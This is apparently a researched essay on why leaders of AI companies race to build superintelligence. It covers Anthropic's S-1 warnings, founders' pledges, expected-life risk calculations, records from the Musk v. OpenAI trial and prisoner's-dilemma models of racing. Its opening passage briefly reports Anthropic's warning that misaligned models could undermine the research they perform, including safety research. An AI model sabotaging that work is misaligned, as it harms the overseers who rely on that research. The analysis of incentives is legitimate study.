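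The S-1 also addresses the risk that a rival automates AI research first. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using its AI to help build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. But the company also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that misaligned models could undermine the research they increasingly perform, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes these warnings. Taken together, the passages suggest that automating AI research is dangerous but that failing to do so would hurt Anthropic's business. On November 2 Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. On November 10 it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from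 future models.

Anthropic could still afford a pause. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the offering, enough to cover almost three years of those average payments with no revenue, though the company would also have to pay its staff. If Anthropic stopped training new models but kept selling the existing ones, it could use the spare chips to serve customers. A pause would mostly threaten its position relative to competitors, and the share price that depends on that position.

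### The pledges to give it away

Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their equity in the company to philanthropic causes. The pledged shares were worth about $79 billion in total at the last private price, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the market price on November 20, they were worth about $114 billion. Amodei has argued that people who get rich from AI have a duty to deal with its economic consequences, and that wealth could become concentrated enough to "break society".

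Anthropic describes the pledge in its S-1 as voluntary and revocable, and its timing and recipients are uncertain. Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, slightly less than 2% of his original holding, into donor-advised funds. The shares were worth about $390 million on November 20. Donor-advised funds are charitable accounts, and he no longer owns what is in them, so he can't take the shares back.

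Anthropic also gives in two ways that are separate from the founders' pledge. It matches some donations, which produced the $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter, and it has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. All shareholders bear the cost of both, so they are better evidence about the company than about what Amodei would personally give up.

Other leaders have made similar promises. In 2012, Musk signed the Giving Pledge, a public but not legally binding promise to give away most of one's wealth. Altman and his husband signed it in 2024. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, said in 2015 that they would give 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes during their lives, through a company they control.

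A founder who gives away 80% of $20 billion still has $4 billion, so this kind of pledge does not prove that he is indifferent to wealth. It is some evidence that he doesn't want an enormous fortune for its own sake, particularly if he gives early and irrevocably. It is almost no evidence about whether he wants power, because, as Sataua notes, a founder can give away 98% of his shares and keep his say in how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

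A sincere pledge may also strengthen the incentive to race. For personal spending, a second billion dollars is worth much less to most people than the first. But a philanthropist's second billion can pay for nearly as many malaria nets or safety researchers as the first, so someone who really means to give away $16 billion has a strong reason to want it to become $32 billion.

### Would more money matter to people who are already rich?

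Altman makes this argument about himself. According to Dina, he told Vanity Fair that money used to motivate him a lot, but that he doesn't want any more "stuff". If this is true of the other leaders too, money can't explain why they are building superintelligence.

The argument is right about consumption. Suppose each doubling of someone's wealth is worth half as much to them as the last, a fairly common assumption in economics. Getting from $50,000 to $20 billion takes between 18 and 19 doublings. The next doubling is then worth about 1/400,000 as much as the one from $50,000 to $100,000, which is too little to justify risking one's life.

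But rich people sometimes still want more shares. In January 2024 Musk, who was already among the richest people in the world, wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of its votes, and that otherwise he would prefer to build products elsewhere. He said he wanted the shares for control. People can also use money to buy political influence and to measure their success against others, and someone with $20 billion can still use more for both.

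The argument also leaves out that some of these people were not billionaires when they chose this career, and that most of their staff aren't now. A chief executive who doesn't care about the share price still has to keep employees and investors who do. So it is reasonable to put less weight on greed when explaining what the richest leaders want, but not to assume that money no longer affects what their companies do.

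### Power, a place in history and longer lives

When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". He added that he did it because it was the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark. His answer is fairly candid, and it fits his lack of shares better than a desire for money would. Hassabis already has his place in history, having shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures, but whoever builds AGI first would presumably be more famous than any living chemist.

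Also, only one group can be first. If a rival would otherwise produce the same medicines a year later, hurrying gets them to patients one year sooner, while the winner gets everything that comes from being first.

Longer life is a gain that leaders would share with everyone who could get the treatment. Several plainly care about it. Altman's stake in Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, was worth $258 million at the end of 2025. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs to discover drugs with AI, and has suggested that AI could help end all disease within about a decade. Zuckerberg and Chan's philanthropy aims to help scientists cure, prevent or manage all disease by the end of the century. Amodei, who has spoken about illness in his own family, wrote in 2024 that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Musk seems to be the exception. He said in 2022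 that people should not try to live for a very long time, because society would stop changing if the old never died.

These investments don't show that the leaders want the treatments for themselves. But most of the seven are between about 40 and 55, so they could reasonably hope to benefit from a breakthrough in the 2030s and fear dying before one in the 2070s.

### How much risk would a selfish person accept?

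Imagine someone with 40 years left to live, who expects 1,000 more if superintelligence goes well and immediate death if it goes badly. Call the risk of death *p*. Building it gives him (1 − *p*) × 1,000 expected years, and never building it gives him 40. The two are equal when

*p* = 1 − 40/1,000 = 0.96.

If he wants only to maximise his expected years, he should accept any risk up to 96%. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and Musk has put it at 10% to 20%. Both men could believe their warnings and still, on this calculation, find the bet very attractive, so their fear of death would not make them careful enough to protect the rest of us.

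However, the calculation is very crude because it gives a year of life in 2900 the same weight as next year. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year would accept a risk of only about 67%. At 3% the limit falls to 30%, and at 5% to about 14%, which is within Amodei's range. How much a leader discounts the future therefore matters more than whether he expects to live for 1,000 years or 10,000.

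It also assumes he must choose between building now and never building. Suppose the risk is 20% today and five years of safety research would cut it to 10%. A man in his forties has roughly a 2% chance of dying in that time. Building now gives him 800 expected years, and waiting gives him about 0.98 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 882. He should wait, even if he cares about nobody else. An 80-year-old with the same selfish aim would have much more reason to hurry, since he might well die before the research was finished. If a careless rival is going to build it next year anyway, waiting no longer lowers the risk.

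Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), develops this kind of reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without a great advance in medicine. In his simplest model, people who kept the death rate of a healthy young adult would live about 1,400 years, and somebody with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 97%. He then accounts for discounting, the declining value of extra years, and safety research that reduces the risk over time. With these additions, long delays are best mainly when the initial risk is high and research is reducing it at a useful but moderate rate. Under many sets of assumptions, his preferred strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using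 it fully.

Bostrom counts everyone alive, and points out that the old and the sick have most to gain from speed. He does not argue that leaders may gamble with other people's lives for their own benefit. But he deliberately leaves out people who have not been born. His earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), argues that if we count all the people who could ever live, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. Anyone who cites the later one in favour of hurrying should explain why future generations don't count.

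In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for economic growth. In his basic example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% risk of losing everything, so society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer.

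| Value of each doubling of income | Years before stopping | Rise in income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 40 | About 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

People who are already comfortable should therefore be very cautious if AI offers only more money, which is the same reasoning behind the claim that billionaires have little to gain. But the caution largely disappears when Jones assumes that AI also improves medicine. Suppose it cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, for people who discount the future by 1% a year. The medicine alone then justifies a one-time extinction risk of about 25%, however little they care about income. For somebody who already has everything money can buy, longer life may be the only personal gain large enough to justify the risk.

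Neither Bostrom nor Jones includes a prize for coming first in these calculations, and that prize is where leaders' interests differ most from the public's. Suppose that superintelligence built a year from now would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that rushing to build it now would raise the chance to 12%. Waiting would mean the deaths of the roughly 60 million people who die each year, or about 0.7% of the world's population. Even counting only people alive today, rushing would lead to about 110 million more deaths on average than waiting. A leader in his forties who rushed would lose about 16 of his 900 or so expected years of life, but he might well accept that loss to be the person who built superintelligence.

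## What do private records show about why they build?

Much of what outsiders know about AI leaders' private motives comes from one lawsuit. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman. Each side could make the other hand over emails, texts and notes, and the case has made thousands of pages of internal documents public, according to CTech's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial*. They include the personal journal Brockman kept while the founders argued about money and control.

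### A charge that nobody decided

*Musk v. OpenAI* went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use them only for the purpose he gave them for. He said Altman and Brockman had broken this trust by turning the charity into a business and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. According to Ruwitch's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), he wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to the non-profit. He also wanted the court to unwind the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever, and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his company xAI.

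On May 18, after two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so they never decided the central charge that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), though the judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding.

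The judge's earlier rulings don't settle the matter either. When she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before the trial, she called whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). In January 2026 she cited Brockman's journal when she sent the case to trial (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). That ruling meant only that a reasonable jury could side with Musk.

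She also told the lawyers not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, Fortune (2026) reported. As a result, the testimony includes a lot about who wanted money and control, but little about whether the founders believed their own warnings.

### Both sides wanted a company

By the middle of 2017, the founders agreed that OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving it. In a July email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Sutskever told Musk that building AGI would probably take less than $10 billion of hardware. He seems to have meant this as good news, but the non-profit raised only about $135 million in total, including Musk's share, according to an earlier post by OpenAI (2024).

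OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed an extract from the notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a "B-corp or C-corp". By B-corp the founders meant a public benefit corporation, while a C-corp is an ordinary American company. Musk added that the non-profit should still exist in some form. His court filing used a shorter extract, quoting him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the same month as the call, he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Two years earlier, he had told Altman that a standard company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better than Altman's plan.

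Musk testified that OpenAI could have a for-profit arm if it capped investors' profits, so he was not arguing that it had to stay purely a charity. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him, he said that whether the arm was acceptable depended on how high the cap was.

### Brockman and the billion dollars

On August 21, 2017, while the founders were negotiating over the new company, Brockman wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the line to suggest that Brockman cared more about becoming a billionaire than about serving humanity.

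OpenAI left this entry out of the longer passages it published in January, but Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives the sentences before it. Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk as the company's leader. He called this the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He testified that a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters.

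In this explanation, Brockman concedes that he wanted a very large fortune. That doesn't show he was building AGI for the money, since the same few lines are also about who should run the company. One equity split that he and Sutskever proposed would have given Musk a bare majority and the two of them 11% each. Brockman's share would have reached $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion. It was strange for an officer of a charity to hope for this, though it would have been ordinary for a start-up founder.

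Better evidence about money comes from an email that Brockman and Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on September 20, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They admitted letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They wrote that they had not pressed the question of who would control AGI because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" This is more serious than the journal entry because it describes money changing what they did on the question that mattered most to OpenAI's mission.

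They also deserve credit for noticing this and saying so, at the risk of losing both partners. In the same email they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that was necessary to work with Musk. Nobody accepted the offer, so we can't tell whether they would have gone through with it.

### The entries about the non-profit

The talks with Musk collapsed that day. Over the following weeks, according to OpenAI, he asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the non-profit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit colleagues away. On November 6, considering how to answer, Brockman wrote that they could not claim to be committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

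The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* describes this as Brockman calling his public commitment to the non-profit mission "a lie", but that leaves out the word "if". In context, Brockman was explaining why he should not make a promise he might break, which is what we would hope for from an honest person.

Another line from the same day is harder for OpenAI to explain. Brockman wrote that he could not see them creating a for-profit without a nasty fight. He predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him", since they still wanted a for-profit but did not want Musk in it. OpenAI says that nobody lied to Musk, that he and his staff knew what the others preferred, and that the others never accepted his terms. Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a non-profit, as Xu reported in *Personal diary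 of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (2026).

The longer passage helps OpenAI a little, because Brockman was imagining a future quarrel, not confessing to something he had already done. But he did write "correctly", and he also wrote "the true answer is that we want him out". The judge cited the journal together with a September email in which Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the non-profit structure. The records still show that by November Brockman wanted a for-profit without Musk, and thought Musk would have a fair complaint if they got one by keeping this from him. Whether they did keep it from him is still in dispute.

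Musk's filing also quoted Brockman's note that "we truly want the b-corp" as proof of a secret plan. Brockman was stating a real preference, but not a decision. In the same notes he ranked three options: a public benefit corporation, then a well-funded non-profit, then quitting to start something new. He also wrote that they preferred the non-profit to joining Tesla, as Musk was urging them to do.

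Brockman wrote the journal's most quoted phrase, "morally bankrupt", after a meeting at which Musk doubted that they could raise enough as a non-profit but encouraged them to try. Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, but not that a for-profit would be wrong in itself. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, a year after Musk resigned and, by OpenAI's account, told the staff to pursue their own way of raising billions. Musk saw the announcement in advance and asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest. He testified that he did not read the "fine print" about the change, according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026).

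Brockman's explanation in court is in some ways more revealing than the entry. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* quotes him as saying that he thought he meant "it would actually serve the mission", but that it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror. He was treating what is good for the mission and what is fair to a colleague as separate questions. Someone who thinks this way could sincerely want to benefit humanity and still break a promise for the sake of it. (By his own account Brockman resisted the temptation, at least while Musk was on the board.)

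Brockman's private writing about safety is just as mixed. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into controlling AI, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that it should not risk destroying the world in a close race. He wrote this privately, so it is better evidence of concern than a press release. But Musk was a donor who cared about the subject, and Brockman put these points under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". On the September call, Musk had also said that it was vital not to lose the moral high ground while they moved away from being a non-profit. Their concern may still have been real, but it is harder to measure because both men apparently saw that a good reputation was useful.

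### Musk, control and Mars

Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the new company, according to a message from Zilis to Brockman, and OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive. In an email of September 13 he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". OpenAI has often emphasised the part about control, while Musk relied on the part about it changing quickly. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* reports his testimony that the arrangement would have been temporary and that, since he was providing almost all the money, "it seems like initial control would make sense".

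The details of his proposal support both sides. Musk would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats. He expected the board to grow to 12 and probably 16 people, and at 16 he would have a quarter of the votes. But he also proposed that nobody could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of the first seven directors could have kept the board from growing, and Musk would have chosen four of those seven. He may well have intended to give up control, but the plan would not have required him to.

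Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk in "Honest Thoughts" that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. To show how much control mattered to him, they noted that he said he hated being a chief executive but insisted on the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and asked why they should build a company in which Musk could do the same.

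Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, since otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. This was a reasonable complaint from a donor, but he did not answer the question about dictatorship. Altman later testified that Musk had been unwilling to sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If that is right, it is stronger evidence of Musk's intentions than anything he said about them, because he would have given up little by signing if he planned to step back.

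Brockman also testified that Musk said he deserved a majority stake because of his business experience and needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. According to The Star's *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026), Brockman told the court, "In the end, he needed full control," and added that Musk said he would decide when to give it up. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, Musk said on a call that he did not care about equity personally and only needed the money for Mars, which makes the demand sound less greedy.

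Reaching Mars is a different motive from both personal wealth and making AI safe. The $80 billion figure comes from the memories of people Musk was suing, and he doesn't appear to have responded to it publicly. But Brockman's journal gives some support to the general point that Mars motivated Musk. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that Zilis had said Musk would not risk his own money on OpenAI because he was "not going to give up on mars". Brockman wondered why not, if Musk really thought that AGI would come first and change everything. Musk may have thought OpenAI would fail however much he gave it. A year later, he put its chance of mattering at 0%.

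Musk's reported remark about his children controlling AGI sounds less like a plan for a dynasty when the question he was answering is included. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that when the founders discussed succession, Musk "surprised us by talking about his children controlling AGI". In Altman's sworn version, the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, and Musk "said something like" he hadn't thought about it a ton, but maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman called this "hair-raising". Musk doesn't seem to have given his own version, and Altman was paraphrasing an opponent's answer to an unexpected question after almost nine years. The remark is poor evidence that Musk wanted his family to rule the world, though somewhat better evidence that he was asking for control of AGI before he had thought much about who should have it after him.

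OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The 2017 emails fit this suggestion, but they also fit sincere distrust of Google and a belief that only he could compete with it, since either motive would have led him to ask for control. If he had only wanted a counterweight to Google, he could still have backed a strong OpenAI that he did not run. Instead, he proposed merging it into Tesla and left when the others refused. He told them that no other option could raise enough money, so this does not fully settle his motive, but control looks like a large part of what he wanted.

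### The questions Altman did not answer

"Honest Thoughts" also had a section for Altman. Brockman and Sutskever told him that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. Then they asked: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" (Altman had published a political platform for California that July and was looking for candidates to run on it.)

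Altman's published reply is a single sentence saying that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. According to Brockman's notes from November 6, less than seven weeks later, Altman said that if the other two would not be happy with a non-profit, they should "figure out the b-corp", and that he cared most about the best output.

In Altman's defence, he may have been flexible about legal forms because he cared about results. In the email, Brockman and Sutskever also credited him with resisting Musk over long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore the issue. Altman said in court that OpenAI was started partly because no single person should control AGI, however good their intentions. But he was Musk's rival for the top job, so his resistance also served his own interests. None of this establishes his primary motivation, and when Vanity Fair raised power as a motive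 nine years after the email, he said that this would be closer to the truth.

### Farrow and Marantz on OpenAI's early years

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than 100 people connected with him. Part of it describes a proposal from OpenAI's early years that some staff called the "countries plan".

Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, which summarises the investigation, Brockman reportedly proposed the opposite, which was to make money for OpenAI by getting rival governments, including China's and Russia's, to bid against each other. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each government would have to fund OpenAI in case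 the others did, making it "kind of dangerous" not to pay. The New Yorker reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees discussed quitting.

OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous". It says people only discussed, at a high level, what frameworks might encourage nations to cooperate, and that nobody took such a plan seriously.

If the New Yorker's version is accurate, this is some of the most damaging evidence about the motives of OpenAI's early leaders. Someone had offered them a way to reduce an arms race, and they were drawn to a plan to profit from it. A leader who wanted the money to build AGI safely might still have been tempted, but he would have had to ignore the effect on everyone else's safety. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time, so the story is unlikely to be a complete invention. But Clark now works for Anthropic and Hedley has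 campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, so both may be biased against OpenAI. A plan that people discuss and abandon is also weaker evidence than one they carry out, and it is unclear how far this one went. Farrow told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that critics described a plot to sell AGI to the highest international bidder, while Marantz said part of the defence was that OpenAI had talked about giving the technology away, not selling it.

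Farrow and Marantz also looked at how Altman persuaded people to join. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI. Marantz said that many of the best researchers were frightened of what they might build and that, according to a lot of people, Altman had to tell them he was as scared as they were. OpenAI could not match Google's pay, so it offered researchers the chance to work for the good guys. Sutskever reportedly turned down $6 million a year at Google to join, which is good evidence that he believed in the project. It is much weaker evidence of what Altman believed, since he needed researchers to believe in the project whether or not he did.

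Marantz thinks Altman's later optimism means he was either lying then or is lying now. But Altman could have changed his mind, and he has said he had to adapt to changing circumstances. Farrow's more sympathetic explanation is that Altman dislikes conflict, tends to tell people what they want to hear, and often believes it as he says it. Altman acknowledges being a people pleaser. If Farrow is right, Altman's private messages are not much more reliable than his public ones, because he would want to please the people he writes to privately too. For example, when he emailed Musk about the dangers of AI in 2015, Musk was rich and already worried about them.

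### How much weight can the documents bear?

Brockman's journal is the best evidence in these records because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone, but people also use journals to try out thoughts they later reject. The emails were part of a negotiation. "Honest Thoughts" may have been sincere, but it was also an attempt to get better terms.

Opposing lawyers then chose which lines the public would see. If an ordinary founder writes something that looks greedy or dishonest out of context once in every 1,000 pages on average, a lawyer searching 5,000 pages has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one such line. A single bad line is therefore very weak evidence of a founder's motives. The line about $1 billion deserves more weight, because Brockman confirmed its meaning under oath and because he and Sutskever made a similar admission in the September email. OpenAI's longer extracts are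 a useful correction to Musk's, but OpenAI chose those too, and at least one has a gap in the middle.

The founders' donations are easier to interpret than their words. In 2015 Musk suggested announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. He gave about $38 million, and says he stopped because OpenAI's leaders deceived him. Also in 2015, Brockman told a potential donor that he would give $100,000 himself and that Altman was giving $10 million. Brockman acknowledged in court that he never made the donation but denied lying. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million at the start and later gave employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that". All three gave less cash than the early pitch had advertised, and all had reasons to overstate the figures, since large commitments attract other donors and staff.

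The documents are also nine years old. In July 2017, OpenAI had about 55 employees and no well-known product. The records are good evidence that ambitions for wealth and control existed before ChatGPT made anyone rich, which counts against the idea that commercial success corrupted pure idealists. They are much weaker evidence of what these people want now. Brockman, for example, already has far more than the billion dollars he asked about and may want something else.

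Very little comparable material exists for the other companies. The lawsuit made public some texts between Zuckerberg and Musk (The Verge, 2026), but no journal by a founder of DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic. Hassabis appears in the 2017 emails only as someone the others feared. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), Amodei helped compile some of the private memos behind the New Yorker's investigation. Those memos are about Altman's conduct, so they show what Amodei thought of his boss rather than what he wanted for himself.

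It is risky to rank the leaders using these records. Judging Amodei or Hassabis more sincere than Brockman, for example, would mean comparing their public statements with his diary. OpenAI's files are public because it began as a charity and then fell out with a co-founder who could afford to sue. Its start as a charity is slightly informative, since Anthropic never had a charity to convert, but neither fact shows that OpenAI's founders were greedier than anyone else's.

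## Would leaders with good motives still race?

A leader could race to build superintelligence without being greedy or wanting power. Someone who wanted only to prevent a catastrophe might believe that superintelligence is coming whatever he does, and that his company would handle it more carefully than whoever would otherwise get there first. If he is right about both, racing may be the best thing he can do, even though his own work is dangerous. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes an extreme form of this "better us than them" argument in a footnote. A company might release a system it considers worse than no system at all, because it thinks a rival's would be worse still.

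### Three companies that began with distrust

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each started partly from this argument, and each time the founders had a particular existing company in mind.

OpenAI's founders worried about Google, which already owned DeepMind. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' emails, includes the May 2015 message in which Altman proposed the project to Musk. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk felt even more strongly, telling Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

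Musk testified at the trial that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI. He then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source non-profit, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. This is only Musk's account. Page did not immediately respond to a request for comment in 2023, when Musk accused him of not taking AI safety seriously (TechCentral). Hassabis doesn't seem to have planned for one mind to rule the world. He had expected scientists and global leaders to govern the laboratory that developed advanced AI, according to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a summary of Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*.

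Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that disagreements about safety were not enough to make him leave, and that he left because he felt he couldn't trust people whose values were "not what they say they are", according to a transcript, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026). A Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which To Vima republished, says that in 2018 Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, but then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him. Amodei had also considered quitting over the reported idea of selling AGI to rival governments, which OpenAI says nobody took seriously. But Hagey and Jin also describe years of quarrels about power and credit, including Amodei's anger at being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.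 Altman has suggested that it suits some people to think only they can be trusted with AI.

By 2023 Musk distrusted both Google and OpenAI. He said that AGI now looked certain, so he could be "a spectator or a participant", and that he did not want one company to dominate (Fortune, 2023). He hoped xAI would be a better alternative to both, according to CMSWire.

### How two careful leaders end up racing

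Suppose two leaders care only about avoiding a catastrophe. Each thinks the risk is 10% if his own company builds superintelligence first and 20% if his rival's does. If neither hurries, each has an even chance of building it first, so each puts the overall risk at 15%.

Now suppose that a leader can race by cutting corners. If only one does, his chance of winning rises to 70%, but his haste adds one percentage point to the risk. He expects a risk of

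0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 1% = 14%.

The leader who held back expects a risk of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% + 1% = 18%. If both race, their chances of winning stay even and the risk rises from 15% to 17%.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back | 15% | 18% |
| He races | 14% | 17% |

To each leader, racing looks one percentage point safer whatever the rival does. Both therefore race, and both face a 17% risk instead of the 15% they would have faced if neither had raced. This is true whichever leader is right about whose company is safer, because when both race, they work more hastily but their chances of winning stay the same.

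This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate but both would do better if both cooperated. The players are usually selfish, but these two want the same thing and race because they disagree about a fact.

A penalty would stop a leader from racing only if it seemed worse to him than the catastrophe risk he thinks racing prevents. Racing adds 20 percentage points to his chance of winning, and he thinks a win for his rival is 10 points more dangerous than a win for himself. He therefore expects the extra chance of winning to reduce the risk by two points and his haste to add one back, so the penalty would have to seem worse than one point of risk. The same penalty works whether or not his rival races.

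Fines are a poor way to do this. California's maximum fine of $1 million would deter our leader only if he valued avoiding one percentage point of risk at less than $1 million, which would mean he valued preventing a certain catastrophe at less than $100 million. It would be better to remove the advantage of cutting corners. If inspectors could delay a racer's model enough that cutting corners gave him less than a 60% chance of winning, he would have no reason to do it.

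He would also stop racing if he trusted his rival more. He now thinks the rival company's risk is ten points higher than his own company's, and racing would no longer be worth it if he thought the gap was less than five.

A rival's promise to hold back is not enough to stop a leader from racing, because racing alone still looks better than holding back together. But each leader should welcome a rule that binds them both, since it would lower the risk from 17% to 15%. A leader who says he races only because he distrusts his rivals, but opposes an enforceable rule covering everybody, needs to explain why.

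### What would make cooperation easier?

Askell and colleagues set out the general condition. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will develop AI responsibly. A company should do so too if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is the value of both being responsible, *b* of being responsible alone, *c* of taking advantage of a responsible rival, and *d* of neither being responsible. Cooperation becomes more likely as *p*, *a* and *b* rise and as *c* and *d* fall. The three researchers count trust, meaning a high *p*, as the first of these five factors. In the two-leader example it makes no difference, because racing is one point better for every value of *p*. The leaders have to change the payoffs, or their opinions of each other's safety, before trust in each other's restraint can help.

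Repetition can give a leader reason to hold back. Suppose each new generation of models is a smaller version of the same game, and if a leader cuts corners once, his rival will cut them in every later round. Cutting corners then gains him one point now but loses him two in each later round. He should hold back if he thinks each round has more than a one-in-three chance of being followed by another, provided his rival can see what he does.

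Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played once. They also question how much a company gains by being first, since later entrants can learn from the leading company's research and the race may have no finish line. A leader who overestimates the benefit of being first will take risks for very little gain.

### Skill, safety and enmity

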